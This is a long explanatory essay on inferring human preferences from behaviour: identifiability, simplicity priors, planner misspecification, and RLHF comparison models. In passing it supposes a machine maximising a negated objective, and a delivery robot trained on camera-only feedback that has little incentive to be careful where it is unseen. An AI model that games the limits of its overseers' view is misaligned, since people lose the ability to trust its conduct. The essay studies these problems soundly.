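|---|---|---|
| 0p | 43% | 27% |
| 10p | 49% | 31% |
| 20p | 8% | 10% |
| 30p | 0.1% | 31% |

The slow route is £1 better if a minute is worth 10p and £1 worse if it is worth 30p. A normal commuter who values a minute at 10p therefore behaves the same as a reversed commuter who values it at 30p, and we could not tell them apart by watching for more mornings.

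Even when people are fully rational, some ambiguity about their objectives remains, but we can reduce it by observing them in environments with different transition probabilities, as Amin and Singh showed. If we don't know how rational the person is, new environments may not help, because the planner can include mistakes for those environments too. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this problem to David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

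### The worst case for a helper

Suppose a machine acts on the person's behalf without knowing their reward function. If it follows policy π, its regret under a reward function *r* is the value of the best policy minus the value of π:

$$\text{Reg}(\pi,r)=\max_{\pi'}V^{r}_{\pi'}-V^{r}_{\pi}$$

Armstrong and Mindermann use a result that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017. If rewards can be anything between −1 and 1, for every policy there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest possible.

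We can prove this by comparing a reward function with its negative. The best policy for −*r* is the worst one for *r*, so

$$\text{Reg}(\pi,r)+\text{Reg}(\pi,-r)=\big(V^{r}_{\text{best}}-V^{r}_{\pi}\big)+\big(V^{r}_{\pi}-V^{r}_{\text{worst}}\big)=V^{r}_{\text{best}}-V^{r}_{\text{worst}}$$

Adding the two regrets cancels the value of the machine's own policy and leaves the gap in value between the best and worst policies under *r*. For the *r* with the widest gap, this sum equals the largest possible regret, so at least one of the two regrets must be at least half that size.

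If each of the commuter's two routes could be worth anything from −1 to 1, the largest possible regret is 2 a morning. A machine that always books the slow route could incur all of that regret, while one that tosses a fair coin would have an average regret of at most 1, and no policy can guarantee a lower average.

This is a worst case over every conceivable reward function, including a wish to waste money, so it doesn't show how badly a machine would probably do. The theorem also wasn't new. In the reviews from NeurIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer recommended giving less space to the theorem and more to the argument about simplicity, which was new.

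### Would the simplest explanation be the right one?

Theorems of this kind, known as *no-free-lunch* theorems, exist for all kinds of learning. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) conclude from them that any method that makes meaningful predictions has to favour some hypotheses over others before seeing the data. The usual choice is Occam's razor, which favours simpler ones.

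Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. A million sevens in a row have low complexity because a short loop can print them, whereas a million random digits almost always need a program about as long as the list itself. The length depends on the programming language, but for any two languages the difference never exceeds a fixed amount, whatever is being described.

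They then construct three compatible pairs from the policy alone, and call them degenerate. The first combines a reward of zero for everything with an *indifferent planner*, which returns the same policy for every reward function. The second combines a *greedy planner*, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else. We already used this trick in the two rooms. The third negates both the reward function and the planner of the second. Its reward function gives −1 for whatever the policy prescribes, and its planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

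For the commuter who makes a needless change of bus, these pairs lead to very different advice:

| Explanation | What the commuter wants | How the commuter chooses | What a helper should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | A cheap, quick journey | Quite well, but has overlooked the direct bus | Suggest the direct bus |
| Indifferent planner | Nothing | By following a fixed routine | It makes no difference |
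| Greedy planner | To do exactly what they do now | By taking the most rewarding action | Leave the routine alone |
| Double negative | To do anything else | By taking the least rewarding action | Break the routine |

All three degenerate pairs are almost as simple as the simplest compatible pair. Suppose the shortest program for any compatible pair is 10,000 bits long. To get the policy from it, we only need to add an instruction to apply the planner to the reward function. To get a degenerate pair from the policy, we add another short instruction, such as "give 1 for whatever this policy does and 0 for anything else". If the two instructions take 50 bits between them, no degenerate pair needs more than 10,050 bits. With *K* for complexity and *c* for the length of the added instructions,

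$$K(\text{degenerate pair})\;\le\;K(f,r)+c$$

for every compatible pair (*f*, *r*). The proof requires a programming language in which the added instructions are short, as they should be in any reasonable one.

But a small difference in length can mean a large difference in probability. A standard simplicity prior halves the probability for every extra bit. If a degenerate pair were 50 bits longer than the sensible one, it would start out about a million billion times less probable. One of the NeurIPS reviewers made the related criticism that the constant in an earlier draft could be large, which would make the results less meaningful.

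Armstrong and Mindermann also consider other measures of simplicity. If we count running time as well as length, the indifferent planner still does well, because it runs the policy once and ignores the reward function. If we only want a simple reward function, the simplest is zero, and if we only want a simple planner, we get the greedy one. We could exclude all three pairs by requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, but this would still allow a mixture that treats the commuter as indifferent in some situations and greedy in others.

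### Reversing the planner and the reward together

We can apply the double negative to any compatible pair, including the sensible one. Define the reversed planner by

$$(-f)(r)=f(-r)$$

Then (−*f*)(−*r*) = *f*(*r*) = π, so the reversed pair is compatible with π whenever the original is. The change adds almost no complexity, because it only inserts two minus signs.

Describing a person as minimising a loss might be no more complex than describing them as maximising a reward. We have described the commuter as maximising −(fare) − *v* × (minutes), but we could also describe them as minimising fare + *v* × minutes, which has fewer minus signs. Control engineers usually write objectives this way, as losses to minimise. Both formulas describe the same person, but a machine that took the second one as a reward to maximise would book the most expensive and slowest route it could find.

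We can easily exclude this mistake by requiring that the planner generally seeks high rewards. Armstrong has said that two bits of information would be enough to rule out the degenerate pairs. But other pairs that are almost as strange would still fit the behaviour, and to exclude all of those we would more or less have to specify the sensible pair ourselves.

### The step without a proof

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. They can't prove this because they have no formal definition of "sensible", and a good definition would probably solve the original problem. Instead, they give three arguments for the conjecture.

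The first is that human biases are complicated. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for various goods. A sensible pair would have to specify how large this effect is for each person and product, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

They also argue that the sensible pair contains information that the policy doesn't, because people disagree about what is rational. Americans and Indians have given systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. People also disagree about the right answer to the Allais paradox, a problem about choosing between gambles, and some change their minds after hearing an opposing argument.

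Finally, people have studied human rationality for thousands of years and nobody has found a simple rule that separates preferences from mistakes.

### Would the same argument defeat physics?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who researches risks from AI, objected that this reasoning would also stop physicists from using Occam's razor. They explain everything that happens, *E*, by applying laws *L* to initial conditions *C*, so that *L*(*C*) = *E*. This also allows degenerate explanations. In one, the universe starts empty and the only law is that *E* happens. In another, the initial conditions are *E* and the laws do nothing. Both are only slightly longer than the simplest explanation, because we can use that explanation to specify *E*. Few philosophers of science would conclude from this that simplicity can't help us find the laws of physics.

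Kokotajlo also pointed out that the sensible pair might be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. Suppose we know which of two routes the commuter would take in each of 1,000 situations. A plain list of the choices takes 1,000 bits. A 200-bit program might produce the same list by excluding the direct bus and minimising the fare plus 6p a minute. If no shorter program produces the list, the degenerate pairs must contain this program or another at least as long, because they have to reproduce the same choices. Someone who checked programs in order of length would then find the sensible pair first.

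If that is how people work, none of the three arguments for the conjecture succeeds. The sensible pair can be extremely complex and still be the shortest explanation of extremely complex behaviour. It can also contain extra information without being longer. For example, the laws of physics may be the shortest way to describe the full history of the universe, even though they also contain information about what would have happened under other conditions. Physicists are still searching for those laws, and the sensible pair could likewise be the shortest explanation even though the search for it is unfinished.

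The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that we don't need to separate a planner from a reward function to predict behaviour, only to answer questions about what would happen if one of them changed. He accepted that the shortest explanation of the universe's history probably couldn't answer such questions either. If it could, he would expect the reason to be that physics really follows simple laws that apply in every state. But he would be astonished if people had a reward function in their heads that drove everything they did. He also said that when many explanations have similar complexity, the correct one is unlikely to be the very shortest. Kokotajlo answered that similar complexity is not the same as equal complexity. We can always add a pointless twist to a theory, but we wouldn't choose the result because it is longer. That answer works if the sensible planner and reward function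 are the theory without the twist, which is the point in dispute.

Armstrong defended the conjecture with an analogy to compressed files. A file that unpacks into two pictures must be larger than one that unpacks into only the first, unless we can easily derive the second picture from the first. The first picture stands for the person's behaviour, and the second for a record of which actions were mistakes and how bad they were. Kokotajlo replied that Armstrong was assuming what he wanted to prove, because if the sensible pair is the shortest program for the behaviour, the record of mistakes adds nothing to its length. Armstrong accepted that this was possible, but took the fact that nobody had found a simple way to derive the record from the behaviour as evidence against it. This is weak evidence, since nobody has found the shortest program for a person's behaviour either.

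Armstrong has a better reply on the double negative. Two explanations of a person can make the same predictions, yet a machine would act very differently depending on which one's reward function it maximised. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, he contrasts this with a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. An engineer could use either that theory or Einstein's, because the predictions are the same. A comment on the same article describes two theories of people that can both fit everything they do, given suitable planners. In one, people drink coffee by mistake and would be better off without it. In the other, their mistake is *not* taking heroin, since they would want it once they had tried it.

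Another difference from physics is that physicists can test the same laws under many initial conditions. To test a planner in the same way, we would have to give the same person a different reward function and see how they behaved.

Kokotajlo's criticism of the conjecture succeeds, and the degenerate pairs alone don't show that Occam's razor would mislead us. But the double negative doesn't depend on the conjecture. A preference for short programs gives us no good reason to choose a reward function over its negative, and that choice matters a great deal to anyone who wants to help the person. Armstrong and Mindermann are therefore right that we need some *normative assumption*. Armstrong later defined this in *normative assumptions need not be complex* as anything that distinguishes between compatible pairs.

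Kokotajlo also suspects that simplicity isn't enough, partly because the shortest description of a brain may not divide into a planner and a reward function. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) gives a possible example. It describes people as completing patterns learned from their society, and treats rational choice as one of the norms they learn. It claims to be simpler than theories that need both a mechanism for maximising utility and a utility function for every context. But that claim refers to the number of assumptions, and a network trained on a lifetime of social experience could still take a very long program to describe.

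### Using bets to find the mistakes

Economists can come close to giving someone a different reward function by offering them money. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, use this to separate people's mistakes from their preferences. They start with choices where the preference is obvious, infer the person's beliefs from them, and compare those beliefs with the facts.

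Suppose we want to know how likely a woman thinks a fair coin is to land tails. We draw a random number *x* between 0 and 1 and let her choose between two bets. The first pays $1 with probability 1 − *x* if the coin lands tails, and the second pays $1 with probability *x* if it lands heads. If she thinks the chance of tails is *q*, she expects to win the first bet with probability *q*(1 − *x*) and the second with probability (1 − *q*)*x*. The first probability is higher exactly when *x* < *q*, so *q* is the value of *x* at which she switches bets.

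In Kőszegi and Rabin's example, a bettor switches at 0.5 if she hasn't seen any tosses, at 0.55 after six heads in a row and at 0.45 after six tails. They think it far more plausible that she believes tails is due after a run of heads (the gambler's fallacy) than that she enjoys betting against streaks. Either would explain her choices.

Once we know about this mistake, we can use it to infer preferences that are less obvious. After six heads, she would rather get blueberries if the next toss is tails and huckleberries if it is heads than the other way round. If *b* and *h* are the values of the two fruits to her, then

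$$0.55\,b+0.45\,h>0.45\,b+0.55\,h$$

so she likes blueberries more. If we had assumed that she knew the coin was fair, both offers would have had the same value and we could not have explained her choice. If we had thought that she expected streaks to continue, we would have concluded that she preferred huckleberries.

Rawat and Rust mention a similar case in sport, where we can assume that a serving player gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. Knowing this reward function makes it easier to infer what the player believes.

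In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the analyst in both examples assumes part of the reward function, learns about the planner from it, and then uses the planner to infer the rest. The bets can't confirm the initial assumption, because someone who hated money and always chose the bet they liked least would make the same bets. Kőszegi and Rabin accept that their method needs assumptions that choices can't confirm, but point out that the same is true of ordinary economics.

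They prove this in *Choices, situations, and happiness* (2008), even for people who never make mistakes. Economists often want to know which situation, meaning which set of options, is best for a person. Kőszegi and Rabin show that any choices are compatible with any situation being the best one. Suppose a person gets 1 point of well-being from the option they choose in each set and 0 from any other. If we add 2 points to every option in one set, the person still makes the best choice from every set, but is now happiest when facing that set, whichever one we picked. As with potential shaping, we have changed how good a situation is without changing what the person does in it.

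For example, someone who always shares money when they can might enjoy having the opportunity. Or they might share only to avoid feeling guilty, and be happier if the opportunity never came up. We can't tell which is true by asking whether they want the opportunity, because declining it is also a way of refusing to share.

We may know that someone has made a mistake without knowing which of their choices was the mistake. Kőszegi and Rabin describe a pregnant woman who plans and expects to give birth without an anaesthetic, but asks for one during labour. She may have underestimated the pain, in which case the later choice is better for her. Or she may have lacked the self-control to carry out her plan, in which case it would have been better to hold her to it.

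Kőszegi and Rabin suggest looking for other behaviour that the two theories predict differently. *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* describes an experiment by Louis Giordano and colleagues that could help with a similar question about addiction. Experienced heroin addicts said how much they would pay to receive a dose of a heroin substitute at a given future time. Those whose cravings were satisfied when they answered offered significantly less than those who were deprived, although both groups were choosing for the same future situation. People who underestimate cravings they aren't currently feeling would behave this way. A lack of self-control doesn't explain the difference so easily, because neither group was deciding whether to take a dose immediately.

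No experiment on behaviour could distinguish a pair from its double negative, because the two predict the same behaviour in every situation. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) proves that a less extreme version of this problem also arises when people learn from experience. Suppose a restaurant serves a good meal 80% of the time, but a customer notices only half of the good meals. The customer will behave like someone who judges every meal correctly at a restaurant that is good 40% of the time. If we see only which restaurants the customer visits, and don't know how good the food is, we can never discover the bias.

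We can learn about a person's preferences without assuming that they are perfectly rational. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues study people who start out choosing badly but improve with practice. One version assumes only that the person's average regret shrinks towards zero over time. From this we can infer which action the person prefers in each state, but not how strongly. The assumption rules out the possibility that the person wants the opposite of what they seem to want and keeps choosing the worst action, because their regret would then not shrink. A reward of zero for everything remains possible, because no action would then cause regret.

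### Discovery or interpretation?

Kőszegi and Rabin treat beliefs and utility as real mental states, so they regard the line between mistakes and preferences as something to discover. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden criticise this whole approach to welfare economics for treating each person as a rational agent with coherent preferences, trapped inside an error-prone psychological shell. They argue that economists have no good reason to think this inner agent exists.

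Armstrong reaches a similar position in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*. He argues that a person's preferences are an interpretation that someone else adopts for a purpose, not a fact about the person. The idea extends the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, in which we predict what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Evolution has given us all similar empathy, so we naturally see others as wanting good things and sometimes failing to get them. A superintelligent machine without this empathy could predict everything we do and still conclude that we were fully rational, and Armstrong says that this conclusion would not be wrong.

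Some recent work on AI systems takes the same view of goals in general. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that we can explain any system with inputs and outputs as pursuing some goal, so we need a further principle to decide which goals are meaningful. According to *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system, and looking inside the system doesn't make the measure objective. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) accepts that experiments could in principle identify the goal of an agent that maximised utility perfectly in every environment, if the experimenters could observe everything and design the environments themselves. But it considers these conditions unlikely to hold for language model agents, and they don't hold for people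 either.

The best case against Armstrong comes from Veedrac, a commenter on his article. Veedrac prefers a happy life to one of pure agony, and says that anyone who denies this is wrong about the world. Veedrac compares preferences to temperature. A temperature scale can give hotter things higher or lower numbers, and neither choice is much simpler, but which of two objects is hotter is still a fact. In the same way, a reward function and its negative may be two scales for the same liking. A person who likes comfort and pursues it is also physically different from one who hates comfort and always chooses what they hate, even if they behave identically. Armstrong answered that a generic outside observer still wouldn't see us as having any particular preferences, and that it is enough for us to have them subjectively.

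Veedrac's argument is stronger than this answer allows. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems concern what we can infer from a policy, and a liking could be a real state of the brain even if the policy doesn't determine it. Their paper contains an example in which the difference lies inside the person. Alice has a very strong hand in a poker game against Bob, who is betting with great confidence. She calls, either because she wants to win the money and judges from the cards that she will probably win, or because she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him and judges from his confidence that she will probably lose. If we could read the procedure she follows, we would see whether she calls when she expects to win or when she expects to lose.

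But this only works if we know what the parts of the procedure stand for. Armstrong and Mindermann wrote Alice's two procedures as short programs, with a variable named for her estimated chance of winning. The states of a real brain have no names, so we would first have to work out which of them represented winning and which represented losing.

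## What goes wrong when the assumed model of the person is false?

We can't tell from behaviour alone how rational a person is, so every practical method assumes a planner, usually perfect optimisation or the softmax model. Real people match neither exactly. Sometimes a small error in the planner causes only a small, tolerable error in the inferred objective, but in other cases a tiny error can make the inferred objective worthless.

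### A lapse that looks like a preference

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a woman called Alice who is walking to lunch. She ignores the nearest branch of a doughnut chain and heads for a vegetarian café, but then comes to a second branch and eats there. She should have gone to the nearer shop if she wanted a doughnut, and kept walking if she wanted the café, so the standard models can explain her route only as a random error.

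Evans and colleagues explain it with *hyperbolic discounting*, in which something *d* minutes away is worth 1/(1 + *kd*) of its full value. Suppose *k* is 1, a doughnut is worth 10 to Alice, and lunch at the café is worth 18. When she sets out, the second doughnut shop is 3 minutes away and the café is 5, so the doughnut is worth 10/4 = 2.5 and the café 18/6 = 3. Two minutes later, the doughnut is worth 10/2 = 5 and the café only 18/4 = 4.5, so she gives in. She would take the same walk if the café were worth anything between 15 and 20.

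If her discount factor β were constant, her plan would not change. Two minutes of walking would multiply the present value of both lunches by the same factor, so she would still prefer the one she preferred at the start.

Another walker, Beth, has similar tastes but knows that she would give in, so she takes a longer route to the café to avoid the second shop. Evans and colleagues consider someone who eats doughnuts on two occasions out of three and takes Beth's detour on the third. A model without time inconsistency infers that this person prefers doughnuts, and treats the detour as noise. Their model gives a 59% probability that the person prefers the café. When they asked 50 people which the person prefers, 54% chose the café. This is weak support, because the margin of error includes an even split, but it suggests that people don't simply count how often someone chooses each option.

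Temptation is only one possible explanation. If a noodle shop on Beth's route was closed, she might have set out for noodles and settled for the café. When Evans and colleagues asked people to explain these walks without telling them what the walker knew, people offered false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation.

### Which errors can a method survive?

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which false assumptions still lead to the right objective. Suppose the analyst assumes a planner *f*, but the person's real planner is *g*. A person with reward function *r*\* then follows the policy *g*(*r*\*). With unlimited data, the analyst settles on some reward function *r̂* that would produce this policy under the assumed planner, so *f*(*r̂*) = *g*(*r*\*). The planner *f* is *robust to misspecification* with *g* if *r̂*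 is always equivalent to *r*\*, or in symbols

$$f(r_1)=g(r_2)\;\Rightarrow\;r_1\equiv r_2\qquad\text{for all }r_1,r_2$$

The definition also requires that the method find an equivalent reward function when its assumption is true, that *f* and *g* differ, and that *g* never produce a policy that is impossible under *f*.

We can call two reward functions equivalent if they have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, if they rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate found exactly which errors in each standard model of behaviour still leave the inferred reward function equivalent to the true one.

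| Assumed model | Finds the right optimal policies | Finds the right ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimality | Only if the assumption is exactly true | Not guaranteed, even if the assumption is true |
| Softmax, with values computed as if the person will never err | If the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | If the person follows the softmax model with any noise level |
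| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | If the person follows this model with any weight on entropy |

An analyst who assumes that people always act optimally will mistake their errors for preferences. If a commuter changes buses needlessly, for example, the analyst will infer that she wanted to change. Even when the person makes no errors, the analyst can't tell from the best policy alone how the other policies compare.

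The softmax model is more forgiving because it allows for mistakes. To find the right optimal policies, it needs only

$$\arg\max_a \pi(a\mid s)=\arg\max_a Q(s,a)$$

in every state, so that the person's most frequent actions are the best ones. Someone who gives in to doughnuts on most days doesn't meet this condition. To find the full ranking, the person must really follow the softmax model, but the noise level can be wrong. If *f*_σ is the softmax planner with noise σ, then

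$$f_\sigma\text{ is robust to }g\iff g=f_{\sigma'}\text{ for some other noise level }\sigma'$$

and σ′ may even depend on the reward function. A wrong noise level multiplies all the inferred rewards by the same positive number, which doesn't affect how they rank policies.

This is consistent with our estimates for the commuter, even though changing σ from £1 to 50p raised the value of a minute from 6p to 13p. The theorem guarantees only that both values rank the slow route first at the current fares, and they do. Suppose the true σ is 50p, so a minute is really worth 13p, but we assume £1 and infer 6p. If the saving on the slow route falls from £2 to £1, the fast route becomes better for the commuter by 31p, but we would expect the slow route to still be better by 39p.

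### A discount factor that is slightly wrong

None of the standard models tolerates an error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities. With subscripts for the values that the planner uses,

$$\beta_1\neq\beta_2\;\Rightarrow\;f_{\beta_1}\text{ is not robust to }f_{\beta_2}$$

$$p_1\neq p_2\;\Rightarrow\;f_{p_1}\text{ is not robust to }f_{p_2}$$

even if we ask only for the right optimal policies. The first result has one exception, for environments where the person's actions make no difference to what happens next.

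Potential shaping leaves behaviour unchanged only if the extra reward now exactly cancels the discounted loss later, which depends on the discount factor β. Suppose a traveller can go straight home for a reward of 1 or go through a park for a reward of 0. A second reward function adds 900 for entering the park and subtracts 1,000 for leaving it one step later. With β = 0.9, these changes cancel, because 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0. An analyst who assumes this discount factor can't tell the two reward functions apart from the traveller's behaviour and might settle on the second. But if the traveller's real discount factor is 0.89, the changes add 900 − 890 = 10 to the value of the park, and the second reward function makes the park the better route. Larger changes to the rewards could produce the same reversal even if the two discount factors were closer together.

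Wrong transition probabilities cause a similar problem when rewards depend on how an action turns out. Suppose a bus is late one day in five, but the analyst thinks it is late one day in ten. If a person's reward is 10 for an on-time bus and −90 for a late one, the analyst calculates an average of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0, the same as for someone who doesn't care about buses at all. The true average is −10.

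*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct ranking of policies, although Skalse and Abate had presumed in 2023 that it would. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when the two rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when the order is reversed. They first remove everything that shaping could have added, along with any shift of reward between an action's outcomes that leaves the action's average reward the same. They then scale both reward functions to the same length and take half the distance between them. Almost all pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart.

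There is a proof that if the discount factor or the transition probabilities are wrong by any amount, no method based on a standard model can guarantee an error below 0.5, so in the worst case the inferred reward function is no closer to the truth than one picked at random.

Small errors in the observed policy can be just as harmful. If σ is £1, the commuter takes the slow route on 50.25% of mornings when it is better by 1p, and on 49.75% when it is worse by 1p. A tiny error in the model or the data could reverse the inferred preference. Requiring rewards to have a certain overall size doesn't rule out people who are nearly indifferent, because a large reward function can consist almost entirely of shaping, with only a tiny remainder that affects behaviour. Skalse and Abate prove that the problem persists for every planner that, like softmax, responds smoothly to changes in the reward.

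These are worst cases over all possible reward functions. An analyst who prefers small rewards would never choose rewards of 900 and −1,000 to explain a walk home. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the allowed reward functions might avoid some of their results, but the restriction helps only if it allows the person's true reward function.

### How large are the errors in experiments?

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how much the estimate θ̂ of a person's reward parameters θ changes when the analyst's model of the person is wrong. They assumed that the data identify a single set of parameters. They measured the error in the model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence *D*, which is zero when the predicted and actual choice probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more.

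Hong and colleagues first prove a negative result for people who choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any limit on the divergence, however small, there is a possible person who stays within it but still leads the analyst to a squared error of more than half the largest possible. In their example, the person picks a number between 0 and 1. High numbers are more rewarding when θ is near 1, and low numbers are more rewarding when θ is near 0. The true θ is near 0, but the person greatly overrates a tiny interval around 1 and picks 1. The analyst, unaware of this, concludes that θ is near 1. The example works only because the person overrates exactly the number that was recorded, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

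Their positive result is a limit on the average error:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\theta-\theta^{*}\|^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}\big[D(\pi_{\text{true}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{assumed}})\big]$$

Halving the divergence halves the limit. The constant *c* measures how sharply the probability of the recorded actions falls as θ moves away from its best value, and the result holds only if *c* is positive everywhere. Roughly, an action that becomes less attractive as θ rises must not become attractive again later. This condition can fail even in simple problems, and Hong and colleagues give an example on a three-by-three grid where moving up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

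They also bound the divergence itself in terms of the error in the discount factor, but this bound can be too loose to be useful. For example, it is about 670 with five actions, rewards of up to 4, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97.

Hong and colleagues ran experiments in three small grid worlds, where a simulated person could stop at a nearby waypoint for a reward of 1 or risk a longer journey past lava to a goal worth 3. The analyst had to infer only the value of the goal. The simulated person either underestimated the 30% chance of slipping in the wrong direction or discounted the future too heavily. In both cases, the error in the inferred value grew less than proportionally with the divergence between the assumed model of the person and the true one. They found the same in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, where the analyst had to infer the position of the landing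 pad.

Researchers recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a policy to copy these players and treated it as the true model of human behaviour. They then inferred the objective under a series of assumed models, ranging from a near-optimal player to the copied policy. The error fell steadily as the assumed model approached the copied policy. This is encouraging, but research on human biases won't necessarily move a model so directly towards how people actually behave.

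The experiments are consistent with Skalse and Abate's theorems because each had a single unknown number within a known range, so the analyst could not add 900 in one place and subtract 1,000 in another. Skalse and Abate also object to measuring errors by the squared distance between rewards. Doubling every reward can make this distance large without changing the ranking of policies, while reversing a set of tiny rewards reverses the ranking but keeps the distance small. Hong and colleagues' results are probably the better guide for an analyst with a few well-chosen features, but the worst cases matter more as the reward function becomes more flexible.

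### When mistakes reveal more

In *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021), a person's irrationality sometimes helps the analyst, unlike in the examples so far. Chan and colleagues simulated people with eight kinds of bias, each a change to one part of the equation that a rational planner solves. For instance, some simulated people overestimated their control over events, and others cared only about the best moment of an experience. The analyst knew the exact bias and used Bayes' rule to infer which of 64 reward functions the person had. The tests used 20 randomly generated environments with ten states and two actions each.

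After observing 30 steps, the analyst could infer the reward function better from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one, for at least one setting of each kind of bias except one based on loss aversion.

Their driving example shows why. A driver wants to merge into a lane and has one of four reward functions, which differ in how much the driver values speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between the same two cars whatever the reward function. One who plans only three or five steps ahead does the same if speed matters little, but otherwise tries to overtake by going off the road.

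| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Typical probability given to the true reward function |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% |

The *log loss* is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the analyst gives to the truth, so lower is better. With four equally likely reward functions, guessing gives 25%, so the far-sighted driver's behaviour tells the analyst almost nothing. In general, behaviour is informative to the extent that people with different objectives act differently. Chan and colleagues measure this by the *mutual information* between the reward function and the policy:

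$$I(r;\pi)=H(r)-H(r\mid\pi)$$

*H*(*r*) is the analyst's uncertainty about the reward function before learning the policy π, and *H*(*r* | π) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A bias can raise the mutual information by making people with different objectives behave differently.

The benefit depends on knowing the bias. When the analyst instead assumed the softmax model, they often did worse than if they had ignored the behaviour and kept the prior. With 64 equally likely reward functions, the prior has a log loss of log 64 = 4.16, so a higher loss means the analyst typically gave the true reward function a probability below 1 in 64. In one grid world, a short-sighted person heads for a small reward nearby because a larger one is too far away for them to consider. An analyst who assumes this person looks far ahead concludes that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large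 one.

An imperfect model of the person can still be useful. In many of the simulations by Chan and colleagues, knowing the type of bias but not its strength was enough to beat the softmax assumption. Even mistaking one kind of short-sightedness for another was better than assuming none. Chan and colleagues explain that they could not have run the same test on people, because nobody has an independent record of people's reward functions.

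### What do people compare?

We can show people two short clips of behaviour and ask which they prefer, instead of watching what they do themselves. Developers of large language models use such comparisons in *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, where they infer a reward function from people's judgements and train the system to maximise it. A judgement is also a choice, so interpreting it still requires a model of the person who made it.

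Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, observed that nearly all such work assumed people compare the total reward *G* within each clip:

$$P(\text{prefer clip 1})=\frac{1}{1+\exp\{-(G_1-G_2)\}}$$

They propose that people instead judge how good the decisions were. The *regret* of a clip adds up how much worse each action was than the best one available:

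$$\text{regret}=\sum_t\big[V(s_t)-Q(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

In the formula above, *G*₁ − *G*₂ then becomes the regret of clip 2 minus the regret of clip 1.

Suppose a person walking home gets a reward of −1 for each step. One clip shows them taking two steps towards home, and the other shows two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the total-reward model predicts that judges will be evenly split. The second clip has a regret of 4, because the walker has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back, so the regret model predicts that 98% of judges will prefer the first clip.

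The total-reward model can also leave the objective badly undetermined. If we add 2 to the reward for every step, the totals of two equally long clips rise by the same amount, so every predicted judgement stays the same. But the reward for each step changes from −1 to +1, so the best plan is now never to go home. Knox and colleagues prove that, under the regret model, unlimited comparisons do identify the optimal policies.

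If people judge by regret but we assume that they judge by total reward, we mistake *Q* − *V* for the reward. This gives the best action in every state a reward of 0 and every other action a negative reward. Like the log-policy reward, this reward works well enough in the original environment but may be wrong once actions have different consequences.

Knox and colleagues tested which model describes people better by asking online recruits to compare clips of a delivery vehicle in a grid world. The regret model predicted their judgements better, and the reward functions inferred with it led to better policies. But this model assumes that people can recognise good decisions, which is less plausible in fields they know little about.

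Judges may also see only part of what happened. Suppose a homeowner compares two delivery robots using a camera at the front door. One robot arrives on time but has broken a vase in the hall, out of view. The other leaves the vase intact but arrives late. The homeowner prefers the first, and an analyst who assumes the homeowner saw everything concludes that the homeowner cares more about punctuality than about the vase.

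A better model would assume that the homeowner compares the robots by expected loss, given what the camera shows. If a broken vase is a loss of 5, lateness is a loss of 1 and the homeowner thinks there is a 10% chance of an unseen breakage, the first robot has an expected loss of 0.5 and is still the better choice. To infer how much the homeowner values the vase, we need to know that 10% estimate, just as we needed to know the umbrella carrier's beliefs about rain. A robot trained on the naive interpretation has little incentive to be careful where the camera can't see.

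### Missing records, poor memory and short foresight

In other cases, the person saw more than the analyst did. A doctor might order a test because a patient looks pale, but the record contains only a normal blood pressure reading. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) looks for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make an expert's actions appear optimal. If a small change is enough, missing information is a plausible alternative to a strange objective or a mistake, though this doesn't prove that the expert saw something that wasn't recorded.

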